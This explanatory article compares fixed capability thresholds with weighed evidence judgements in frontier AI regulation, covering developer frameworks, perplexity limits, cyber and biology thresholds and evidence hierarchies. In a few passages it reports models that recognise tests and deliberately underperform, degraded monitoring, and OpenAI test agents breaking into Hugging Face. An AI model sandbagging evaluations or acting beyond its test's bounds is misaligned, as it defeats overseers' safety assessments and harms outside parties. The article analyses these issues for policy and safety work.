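# Bright-Line Capability Thresholds and Composite Evidence Judgements in AI Regulation

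## Two ways to decide whether an AI model is too dangerous

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their developers test them before release for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, mainly hacking, automating AI research, and helping with chemical and biological weapons. Most of these abilities also have good uses. A model that can find out why a virology experiment failed is useful to a vaccine laboratory, and perhaps also to someone who wants to make a weapon. Somebody therefore has to decide when a model is capable enough that it needs stronger safeguards or should not be released.

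One way to decide whether an AI model is too dangerous is to set a *bright line*, a rule that determines what the developer must do by whether one measured result is above or below a fixed value. The other is to make a *composite evidence judgement*, in which assessors weigh several kinds of evidence and no single result is decisive. Traffic law uses both. A driver doing 75 in a 70 zone has broken the speed limit whatever the weather, but whether someone is guilty of careless driving depends on the weather, the traffic and what the driver did.

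### Who decides, and what turns on it

In practice, the developer decides first. The large developers have published frameworks that describe dangerous levels of ability and the precautions each level requires. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these frameworks typically apply two tests in sequence. Developers first ask whether the model could enable extreme harm if released without additional safeguards. If it could, they add safeguards and then ask whether the model is safe enough to deploy or train further. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards. Governments set legal requirements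 through statutes such as the EU AI Act and laws in California and New York. Courts are involved last, when a judge must rule on whether a developer followed the law or whether a regulator had grounds to act.

A finding may only bring the developer under a law, with duties to test and report, or it may oblige the developer to add safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for instance, describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity protections and is open to everyone, while organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos.

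The developer may instead hold the model back. OpenAI's framework bars deployment of a model at its "High" level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at its highest level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an unreleased model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it released the model with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

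### An invented case

Suppose a regulator worries about models that would help untrained people make a biological weapon. It picks a test of practical virology on which human specialists average 50%, and rules that any model scoring 50% or more must have stronger safeguards before release. A new model scores 48%, so the rule does not require them.

A red team, a group of experts who play the part of attackers, has also tested the model for two weeks. They are worried because it caught mistakes that normally stop a beginner. In a small trial, 6 of 20 novices with access to the model completed a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work, compared with 3 of 20 who had only a search engine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An older model of similar strength has been on sale for a year with no known harm.

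The test, the red-team exercise and the trial are all *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do in some field. Their results depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting the model to perform at its best. Testers may let the model reason at length, give it software tools, or use a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends matching this effort to what a realistic attacker could manage. If the regulator's testers did less than that, the 48% score understates what the model can do. Even with perfect elicitation, a score on a virology quiz would remain a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for the harm the regulator cares about.

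Under the bright line, the model needs no extra safeguards because its score is below 50%. The red team's worry doesn't affect the outcome. If the score had been 51%, the older model's clean record wouldn't have helped the developer either. Ignoring such evidence is a drawback of the rule, but it gives the regulator a decision that anyone can work out from the score alone.

A panel of assessors would probably give the two-point shortfall little weight, since a slightly different set of questions could reverse it. The red team's report is more direct evidence of what beginners could do. The trial's result suggests danger but is inconclusive, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a negative result may reflect such a trial's size or design rather than a limit of the model.

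The panel needs to know what protections the older model had before relying on its record. A comparison with an earlier model supports release in two situations: the earlier model was safe without safeguards and the new one is less capable, or the two are similar and the new one will have the same safeguards. If the older model ran behind strong filters, its record is a reason to put filters on the new one. A year without known harm is also weak evidence, because few people attempt this kind of harm and investigators might not trace it to a model.

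On this evidence, a cautious panel would require the safeguards. It would find an outright ban harder to justify, because the trial and the comparison leave real doubt, and an unnecessary ban does far more harm than unnecessary safeguards. A panel that trusted the red team less, or the older model's record more, could reasonably require nothing.

### Formula or human judgement

The regulator could also make a composite judgement with a formula instead of a panel. It would give each piece of evidence an alarm score from 0 to 100, multiply each score by a weight, and require safeguards whenever the total reaches 50. The table applies two sets of weights to the invented model, neither of which looks unreasonable.

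| Evidence | Alarm score | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology test | 48 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Red team | 75 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Human trial | 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Older model's record | 20 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Weighted total** | | **53.7** | **45.2** |

The model needs safeguards under weights A but not under weights B. Once the regulator has fixed the weights, two offices with the same inputs will always reach the same result, whereas two panels might not. But the formula still depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose the weights and turn "the red team is worried" into 75. A weighted sum also lets a reassuring item cancel an alarming one, even where the alarming item should be enough by itself to require safeguards, and it cannot account for evidence that its designers did not foresee. A panel can handle both problems, but its members may disagree, give in to pressure, or find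 it hard to explain afterwards why they gave one report more weight than another.

A weighted total with a cut-off is a composite measure that the regulator applies as a bright line. Indices of this kind exist, though developers have tended to use them as one input among several. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 161.98, with a margin of error from 158.20 to 169.00, on a general capability index that the company adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic used the score, along with redacted internal measures and its staff's experience of working with the model, to check whether AI progress was speeding up.

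### False alarms and misses

Either approach can treat a safe model as dangerous, which is a *false alarm*, or a dangerous model as safe, which is a *miss*. If the hypothetical model would help novices build a weapon, the bright line has produced a miss; if not, the cautious panel has produced a false alarm. The regulator can trade one error for the other by moving the line. Lowering it to 45% would catch this model, but also every harmless model that scores between 45% and 50%.

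How far to move the line depends on what happens when a model crosses it. If the only consequence is more testing, a false alarm does little harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may deliberately send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running an unnecessary test. A false alarm does more harm if it triggers safeguards. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. The harm is greatest if the model is held back, because everyone loses its benefits. A 50% line that is sensible for one of these consequences may be far too low or too high for another.

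### Four things that people call a threshold

The threshold in the invented case is a test score. People in this field also use the word "threshold" for other quantities, and a claim about one kind of threshold may not hold for another.

*Training compute* is an input, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the EU AI Act and some state laws use it to help determine which models they cover. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds describes compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and some very large models are harmless. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using it only as an initial filter.

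*Pretraining loss* is a proxy somewhat closer to ability. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. To calculate the loss, developers take text the model has not seen and average −ln *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better prediction. Developers can calculate both during training, and a limit on perplexity is one of the bright lines now under discussion. However, perplexity on general text is little guide to a model's ability in a specific field such as virology.

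A *test score*, such as the invented 48%, directly measures performance in the relevant field. Unlike a count of operations, it is available only once there is a model to test, and it varies with how testers elicit the model's abilities.

A *capability described in words* comes closest to the harm itself. Most developers' frameworks rely on such thresholds. Anthropic's policy sets one at AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A limit on risk, such as the added probability of an attack that kills some number of people, would be more direct still. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues consider such limits more principled, but think risk is too hard to estimate reliably at present. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help choose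 capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

### Why a verbal threshold takes judgement

Compute, loss and test scores are numbers, so any of them can serve as a bright line. "Significantly helps novices" requires someone to decide how much help is significant and compared with what, though people speak of models "crossing" it as if it were a bright line too. OpenAI's version uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, but it refers only to "meaningful" assistance to novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the invented case, the model raised the success rate from 15% to 30% in a tiny sample. Even if that increase were real, the trial would not establish whether it was significant.

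A threshold that includes a number can still be hard to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but the company must also find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computers, caused much of the doubling. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold at that time required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The same month, in a post on version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described its pre-set capability levels as "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

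The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 is a real case similar to the invented one, except that the scores fell just above the marks. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything over 0.80 as notable. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade commercial screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model could significantly help people with basic training, but still applied the corresponding safeguards. A bright line at 0.80 would have led to the same safeguards with much less argument.

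A bright line could have reversed Anthropic's verdict on its higher biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. On an RNA design task, Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of human participants, the lower of two marks Anthropic had set. The company still judged that the model fell short of the threshold, mainly because red-teamers found its ideas unoriginal and its strategic judgement poor. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, also found that most of the determination depended on this human testing. Anthropic regards the RNA task as an early indicator that cannot settle the matter alone, so it never meant the mark to be a bright line. It also gave the model wider biological safeguards than it gives weaker models, even though it had judged that the model did not cross the threshold.

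## The case for one decisive line

Claude Mythos 5.1 beat the mark Anthropic had set on the RNA design task, and the company's assessors then explained why the model still fell short of the capability threshold. Their reasons may have been good, but supporters of bright lines object that the assessors gave them when the company already had a finished model it wanted to sell.

### Deciding before the pressure arrives

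People set a limit more honestly when they don't yet know whom it will hurt. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* applies this argument to limits on risk. Companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that an estimated risk is acceptable, and a criterion fixed in advance makes that harder. The criterion also ties the estimate to an action. Without a criterion, a company can commission a careful estimate, find it worrying and carry on. Both points apply equally to limits on test scores or pretraining loss.

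When *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* appeared in June 2024, sixteen companies had just promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The paper draws examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An aircraft designer knows the target years before the first flight and cannot decide afterwards that one in ten million was good enough. Even so, the paper advises against making a risk limit the sole basis of a strict rule for AI, partly because a company could pass by producing low estimates. It therefore supports setting numbers early more than it supports basing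 a decision on one number.

A threshold written in words is easier to renegotiate after a company has seen the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic applied its threshold for novel weapons to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold, taken at face value, covered that model and "many models already". It called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risks its policy focuses on, found that the model had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger. But when a company reinterprets its own limit at that stage, outsiders have trouble telling whether it is making a sensible correction or an excuse.

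Some developers have written numerical thresholds into their policies. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, said in 2024 that once one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, the company would adopt a full programme of dangerous-capability tests before releasing the model or developing it much further. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, and an answer rate below 5% on restricted queries. xAI's thresholds limit how a model behaves rather than what it can do, and 50% is a lenient limit for dishonesty. Precommitment ensures only that somebody chose the number early, and a company choosing alone can pick one it expects to meet.

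Anthropic ran trials to measure how much its models help people write weapons-related laboratory protocols, and had registered a twofold improvement in scores as its signal. Claude Opus 4 produced a 1.82-fold improvement and Opus 4.5 a 1.97-fold one, and assessors then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the later decline may be noise. A strict line at two would have cleared Opus 4.5 by a meaningless margin. Defenders of such a line can answer that any rule has close calls, and that at least nobody could have moved this one after seeing the result.

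### One line for every company

A limit that one company sets for itself does not bind its competitors. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society effectively only if all the relevant organisations offer similar protection. A developer that holds a model back loses customers, and the public gains little if a rival releases a model with the same ability a month later. A common line reduces this problem because each company that stops knows the others must stop at the same point.

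That only works if rivals can check one another. A company has little reason to hold back just because a competitor's experts have weighed all the evidence and feel comfortable, but it has more reason to trust a score that an outsider can reproduce. Anterola and colleagues complain that developers often rely on private internal tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. They propose common minimum thresholds, each with a shared way of measuring it, and would let any company adopt stricter ones.

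Two models released in April 2026 were tested on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High under its framework, added safeguards and set up an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic had never set one. An earlier version of its policy left the level undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. A company without a threshold may still take precautions, but it has not promised to. A common threshold of one completed attack would have required the same response from both companies in the same month.

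It is easier to check whether a line has been crossed than to enforce it. Anterola and colleagues note that no existing body can compel the necessary audits and punish a company for missing a shared minimum. California's SB-53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. For now, a common line would depend on companies agreeing to it.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

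OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for such an agreement on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*(next token) over text the model has not seen, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The values of −ln *p* are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is 1.03 and the perplexity is *e*^1.03, or 2.8. The token given a probability of 0.1 accounts for most of the loss, while the one given 0.9 adds almost nothing.

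A model that predicts a text well can also compress it into a smaller file, because a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. Pachocki thinks the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a very large predictor, and that most other techniques only harness it.

OpenAI published loss figures for its own models with the proposal. The values in the first column below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), except for the window, which Pachocki gives in the post itself. The other two columns are calculated from the first, assuming natural logarithms. The last column shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

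| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Window where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The model behind the original ChatGPT and one that does original mathematics are ten percentage points apart. If abilities change that much over such a small range, a limit has to be precise to be useful.

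Pachocki chose this measure mainly because he thinks surprising new abilities usually come from progress in compression. A limit on loss could then cover abilities that nobody has thought to test for. He expects "further transformative capabilities" in the window, but does not know what they will be and warns that developers "may not be testing for them today". This is the best argument for a general measure over a collection of specific tests, because a panel cannot weigh evidence about an ability it has not imagined. He also expects the panel's evidence to get worse as current ways of auditing a model's behaviour degrade and models more often recognise that they are in a test or in training.

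Perplexity would apply as a measure no matter how much of the research AI does itself. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, Faisal (2026) also recounts the argument that perplexity has remained a reliable gauge while benchmarks have gone stale within months of release.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that there is not much time to negotiate. They track loss on a fixed set of unseen data from the company's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to these figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the faster rate and in nearly three years at the slower one. The acceleration could be partly an artefact, as the researcher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI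 admits that the set of unseen data is small, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies could then agree on the next limit. By the time anyone first used models near the window, the companies would also have developed shared norms for evaluating those models and for attacking their safety cases (structured arguments that a model is acceptably safe).

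OpenAI's proposed limits are not a pure bright line. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the key passage, in which OpenAI calls for limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". If those other measurements can override the loss figure, someone has to weigh them. Several OpenAI employees told early critics that the company was not yet making a specific proposal, so the loss window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, not the limit itself. A limit meant to buy time before those abilities arrived would have to be set at a higher loss.

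The condition for moving past a limit takes even more judgement. Experts would have to decide whether a new monitoring method counts as a successor to the old one, whereas anyone can compare 0.71 with 0.70. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that Pachocki does not say who would decide this. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, companies would have to choose between staying at the line indefinitely and crossing it on the basis of an argument, and the line was meant to prevent that choice.

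### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki names himself. One is that developers' figures are hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models predict a passage equally well, −ln *p* might add up to 90 for each. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens would then have a loss of 0.90 per token. One that splits it into 130 would have a loss of 0.69 and appear to have reached the window. This problem seems fixable. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would give both models the same figure, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing everyone.

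Perplexity is also not tied to evaluations that people can act on. A score on a virology test at least suggests biological safeguards, whereas a loss of 0.70 does not indicate which safeguards a model needs. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity. Larsen and colleagues think the missing tie to evaluations matters mainly for deciding when to impose a limit, and they believe there are already enough reasons to slow down.

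More seriously, the measure misses progress made after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight models, ability at a fixed perplexity has risen about half as fast as ability at the frontier. If the most advanced closed models behave similarly, a cap would slow progress but not stop it.

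The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, which is above zero because some of any text is impossible to predict. The companies therefore cannot tell how much more progress is possible below a proposed limit, or whether the next 0.02 reduction in loss will be worth as much as the last.

Larsen and colleagues add their own objection that researchers could keep inventing better training methods while the limit held, so a company that later broke it, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates, because a temporary delay has some value and companies could tighten a flawed standard over time. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, since it at least involves a concrete measurement. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who analysed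 OpenAI's figures, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Neither Cotra nor Larsen and colleagues endorse perplexity as the only limit, and Larsen and colleagues think a lasting slowdown would need others too.

### Deriving a line from expected harm

Perplexity is a general measure, and choosing a limit for it means guessing what lies on the other side. Anterola and colleagues start from the harm instead. For each way of misusing a model, they calculate

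expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed across all types of attack. Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud a million times a year, succeed 0.1% of the time, and do $50,000 of damage with each success. The expected harm is $50 million. If a model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 0.15%, the total becomes $150 million, so the model has added $100 million. A multiplier then adjusts for who can use the model. It is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for vetted access, and can be higher for downloadable weights.

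The researchers have data to apply this framework to cyberattacks, though much of it is weak. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. Every dollar figure scales with the starting estimate, so the interval alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion for the added cost. The researchers assumed the split between types of attack and the multipliers for access. They also set the benefit of AI to defenders at zero, although nearly three quarters of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes, where they think defensive AI is most mature.

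The firm conclusion rests on a less fragile result. Even if AI defences cancelled all the added harm from common crimes, about $18 billion would remain, far above the $1 billion reference point. The $1 billion figure comes from California's law, where it applies to damage from a single incident rather than a year's total, so the comparison is rough. Restrictions on access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the central estimate below $1 billion. Nobody has shown that any real system of vetting and monitoring achieves this.

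The harm model explains why the cyber line matters, but the line's position depends on an observed jump in ability rather than on any of these dollar figures. Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing the 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero. They chose zero because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and because a developer can dispute a cut-off of, say, 5% more easily than the difference between never and sometimes.

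Testers would have to fix in advance the number of attempts, the software around the model and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The budget matters because the model succeeds more often as it gets more tokens, with no plateau so far. A model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed for an attacker who gives it more.

Anterola and colleagues also try to stop one lucky attempt from deciding the result. Their rule applies only if the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval is above zero. This safeguard does not work as intended, because any success puts the lower end above zero. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%. A model that truly succeeds 5% of the time would therefore cross the line in about 40% of ten-attempt tests. The regulator could require two or three successes instead, but would then have to defend that number.

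The line has also quickly become outdated. OpenAI concluded in September that Astra met its much higher Critical threshold for hacking, so one completed attack no longer separates the most worrying models from the rest. Anterola and colleagues anticipated this by proposing higher lines for finding vulnerabilities and for breaking into well-defended systems. They describe the lowest line as a minimum for setting and auditing thresholds and leave the release decision to a wider assessment.

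### Why biology has no such line yet

The same formula fails for biological weapons because there is no data for any of its three terms. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete modern attack, and the harm per success is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each quantity, but they have no record of past attacks to check their estimates against, whereas cybersecurity estimates can eventually be checked against breach reports.

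Anterola and colleagues break a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of getting through each. Current models help most with information, especially for planning, where test scores are already close to their maximum. If that help doubles the chance of getting through planning, it doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds. But if an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a usable weapon, the doubled chance of success is still tiny. The stages that require materials and laboratory skill keep the overall chance low, and few tests cover them. They also find signs that design software and laboratory automation are making those stages easier, so the overall chance may not stay low.

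A biological line would therefore need estimates of how much a model helps at the difficult stages. Anterola and colleagues sketch one that would apply when simulations show a large enough increase in the chance of success, perhaps twofold, concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery. They call it a target specification because the estimates it requires do not exist. No current biology test combines coverage of the full chain, room for stronger models to score higher, and validation by the wider field. A regulator could still draw a line at some score on a virology quiz, as in the invented case, but could not derive that score from expected harm.

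### A line for the pace of AI research

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues drop the formula and look for a threshold that the leading companies have already implicitly accepted. They propose drawing the line at a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for at least three months. An auditor would choose a measure of progress (they suggest benchmark scores), establish its past trend, and check whether a model had broken it.

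Three months at five times the normal pace produces fifteen months of progress, twelve more than the trend. At double the normal pace, the figure in Anthropic's threshold, gaining the same twelve takes a full year. Anterola and colleagues base their version on OpenAI's threshold because it requires the extra progress in less time, and so takes a more advanced model to reach. The drawback of building a common minimum from existing policies is that the company with the most demanding definition of danger determines when everyone must act. The line also reacts late, because by the time anyone can confirm three months of faster progress, the model responsible has been in use for at least that long.

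The result also depends heavily on the measure of progress. The paper came out in July 2026, before OpenAI published its loss figures. Cotra and colleagues fitted a trend to those figures in which loss has fallen about seven times faster since February than before. That would satisfy the numerical part of the line with months to spare. A benchmark whose scores were already rising quickly in 2024 and 2025 might show a much smaller change. Even with the loss figures, an auditor would have to show that a model caused the acceleration.

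## The case for weighing a body of evidence

An auditor who wanted to know whether a model had caused a burst of progress would have to look at hiring, computer purchases and how researchers spent their days, and then weigh all of that evidence together. Supporters of composite judgement think most questions about dangerous AI require the same approach. The danger depends not only on a model's ability but also on the safeguards around it, who can use it, and what those people want and already know.

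Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 would get the same score on a test of raw ability, because they differ only in their safeguards and in who can use them. If Anthropic removed Fable's safeguards, the danger would rise without any change in the score. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that might escape their developers' control. Apollo, which tests models for such behaviour, says many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself. For instance, a test of the model alone cannot measure whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, or what staff do when they see something worrying.

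*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, guesses that the first people to use AI in a biological attack will be those who could almost have done it alone and got a little extra help, rather than complete novices. A threshold based on how much a model helps beginners could miss the help it gives these more skilled attackers.

### Faults that different kinds of evidence do not share

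SecureBio supports testing models, but it lists seven ways that tests of biological ability can go wrong. A score usually understates ability, because a determined user may elicit more than the testers did, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. A score can also overstate ability if the model memorised answers that leaked into its training data. Even an accurate score is only a proxy, because answering textbook biology questions is very different from coaching somebody through real laboratory work.

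A model's usefulness can also jump when its ability passes a certain point. Use of coding agents grew quickly as soon as they were good enough for many real jobs, and nobody can say in advance where such a point lies in biology. Once scores trigger rules, developers have a reason to keep scores low. The most realistic tests may be too dangerous to publish, which limits outside checking. Models also soon reach top marks, so testers have to replace a test before they have learned much about what its scores mean.

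The case for weighing evidence depends on these faults differing between kinds of evidence. Memorised answers inflate a quiz score but are less useful to a novice whose experiment has just failed, so a trial with people could show that the score was too high. A trial with 20 people in each group can easily miss a modest effect, while a set of good quizzes can detect small differences between two models. An expert who questions a model for two weeks may find an ability that none of the quizzes covered. If a quiz and a red team each missed one dangerous model in five, for unrelated reasons, both would miss only one in 25.

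Different pieces of evidence are not always independent. A model that hides its ability whenever it recognises a test could appear less capable than it is in both a quiz and a red-team exercise, so the second reassuring result would add almost nothing to the first. Assessors who treat five such results as independent can end up more confident than someone who relied on one, with little more reason to be.

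Assessors can also use evidence that nobody planned to collect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo points out that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A rule based on a pre-release score would have had no score to use at that point. After a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). People can respond to such conduct whether or not a threshold describes it, but only after it has happened. A panel can therefore also miss abilities that nobody is testing for, as Pachocki worries, until a model displays them.

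### SecureBio's ranking of biological evidence

SecureBio ranks evidence about biological risk by how convincing it is. The table runs from the weakest level to the strongest.

| Level | Example | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Past attackers failed at steps where AI might help | The risk deserves investigation | Does not persuade sceptics |
| Test of the model | Virology questions, simulated research tasks | Whether the model has some knowledge or skill | Nobody knows well how scores relate to harm |
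| Controlled trial with people | Novices attempt laboratory work with and without AI | Whether people succeed more often with the model | Costs millions of dollars and dates quickly |
| Incident or near miss | An attacker used a model | The danger is real | Comes too late, and AI's part in it is hard to prove |

Tests of a model vary widely in quality, and multiple-choice questions are among the weakest. Better tests include open-ended research questions whose answers have already been established by experiment, and long interrogations by experts looking for rare knowledge. According to SecureBio, a task in which the model redesigns an actual pathogen's genome is much more convincing than a multiple-choice test on college virology.

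Trials with people are stronger evidence because they measure whether people succeed more often with the model, which is what the regulator cares about. But a badly designed trial can be falsely reassuring, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. The tasks may be too hard for anyone, or the trial may be too short. Members of the control group may use AI without meaning to, because many ordinary tools now include it. SecureBio says that recruiting ten friends and renting a laboratory for a weekend is hardly better than collecting anecdotes. In its view, only one trial so far, by the group Active Site, has been large enough.

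Trials are too expensive to rely on alone. Developing a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on each new model costs a fraction of that. A trial with enough participants costs millions, so researchers might repeat one every year but not for every release. Developers may also have replaced the model by the time the results are out.

SecureBio proposes using each level to calibrate the one below. Researchers running a trial would record how participants used the model and where it failed to prevent a mistake. They would then write test questions about those mistakes and check whether models that do better on them also help people more in the laboratory. If so, the questions could replace a trial for later models at about a tenth of the cost. Vaccine researchers similarly use an easily measured immune response to estimate whether a vaccine will protect people.

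A reader of SecureBio's article adds that a trial showing that a model helps novices is much more informative about the next model than a trial that finds no help. If one model helps novices, its more capable successor presumably does too, and the question becomes whether the safeguards are holding.

Even an actual attack might not settle the argument, because investigators would have to show that the attacker would have failed without AI. SecureBio notes that the investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo took years. It concludes that regulators must act on weaker evidence here than they would accept for a new drug, because the harm from waiting for certainty could be so much greater.

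### From evidence to a decision

After assessors judge how far to trust each piece of evidence, they still have to decide what to do. A *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, sets out the reasoning that connects the evidence to that decision. For example, a developer might use one to argue that a model is safe to release without biological safeguards because it is not able to do much harm.

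The developer starts with a testable claim that, for the next six months, public access to this model will not significantly improve a beginner's chance of producing a dangerous virus.

The argument is that beginners mostly fail at practical laboratory work, so a model would have to help them find out why their experiments go wrong. A model that could do this would score well on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. This model scores badly, so it cannot give beginners the help they need.

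Each step needs evidence. The developer cites trials in which beginners failed, with notes on where they got stuck. It shows that practising virologists average 50% on the troubleshooting test, while beginners with a search engine average 15%. It also reports that the model scored 16%, even after testers removed its refusal training, gave it laboratory manuals and let it attempt every question several times.

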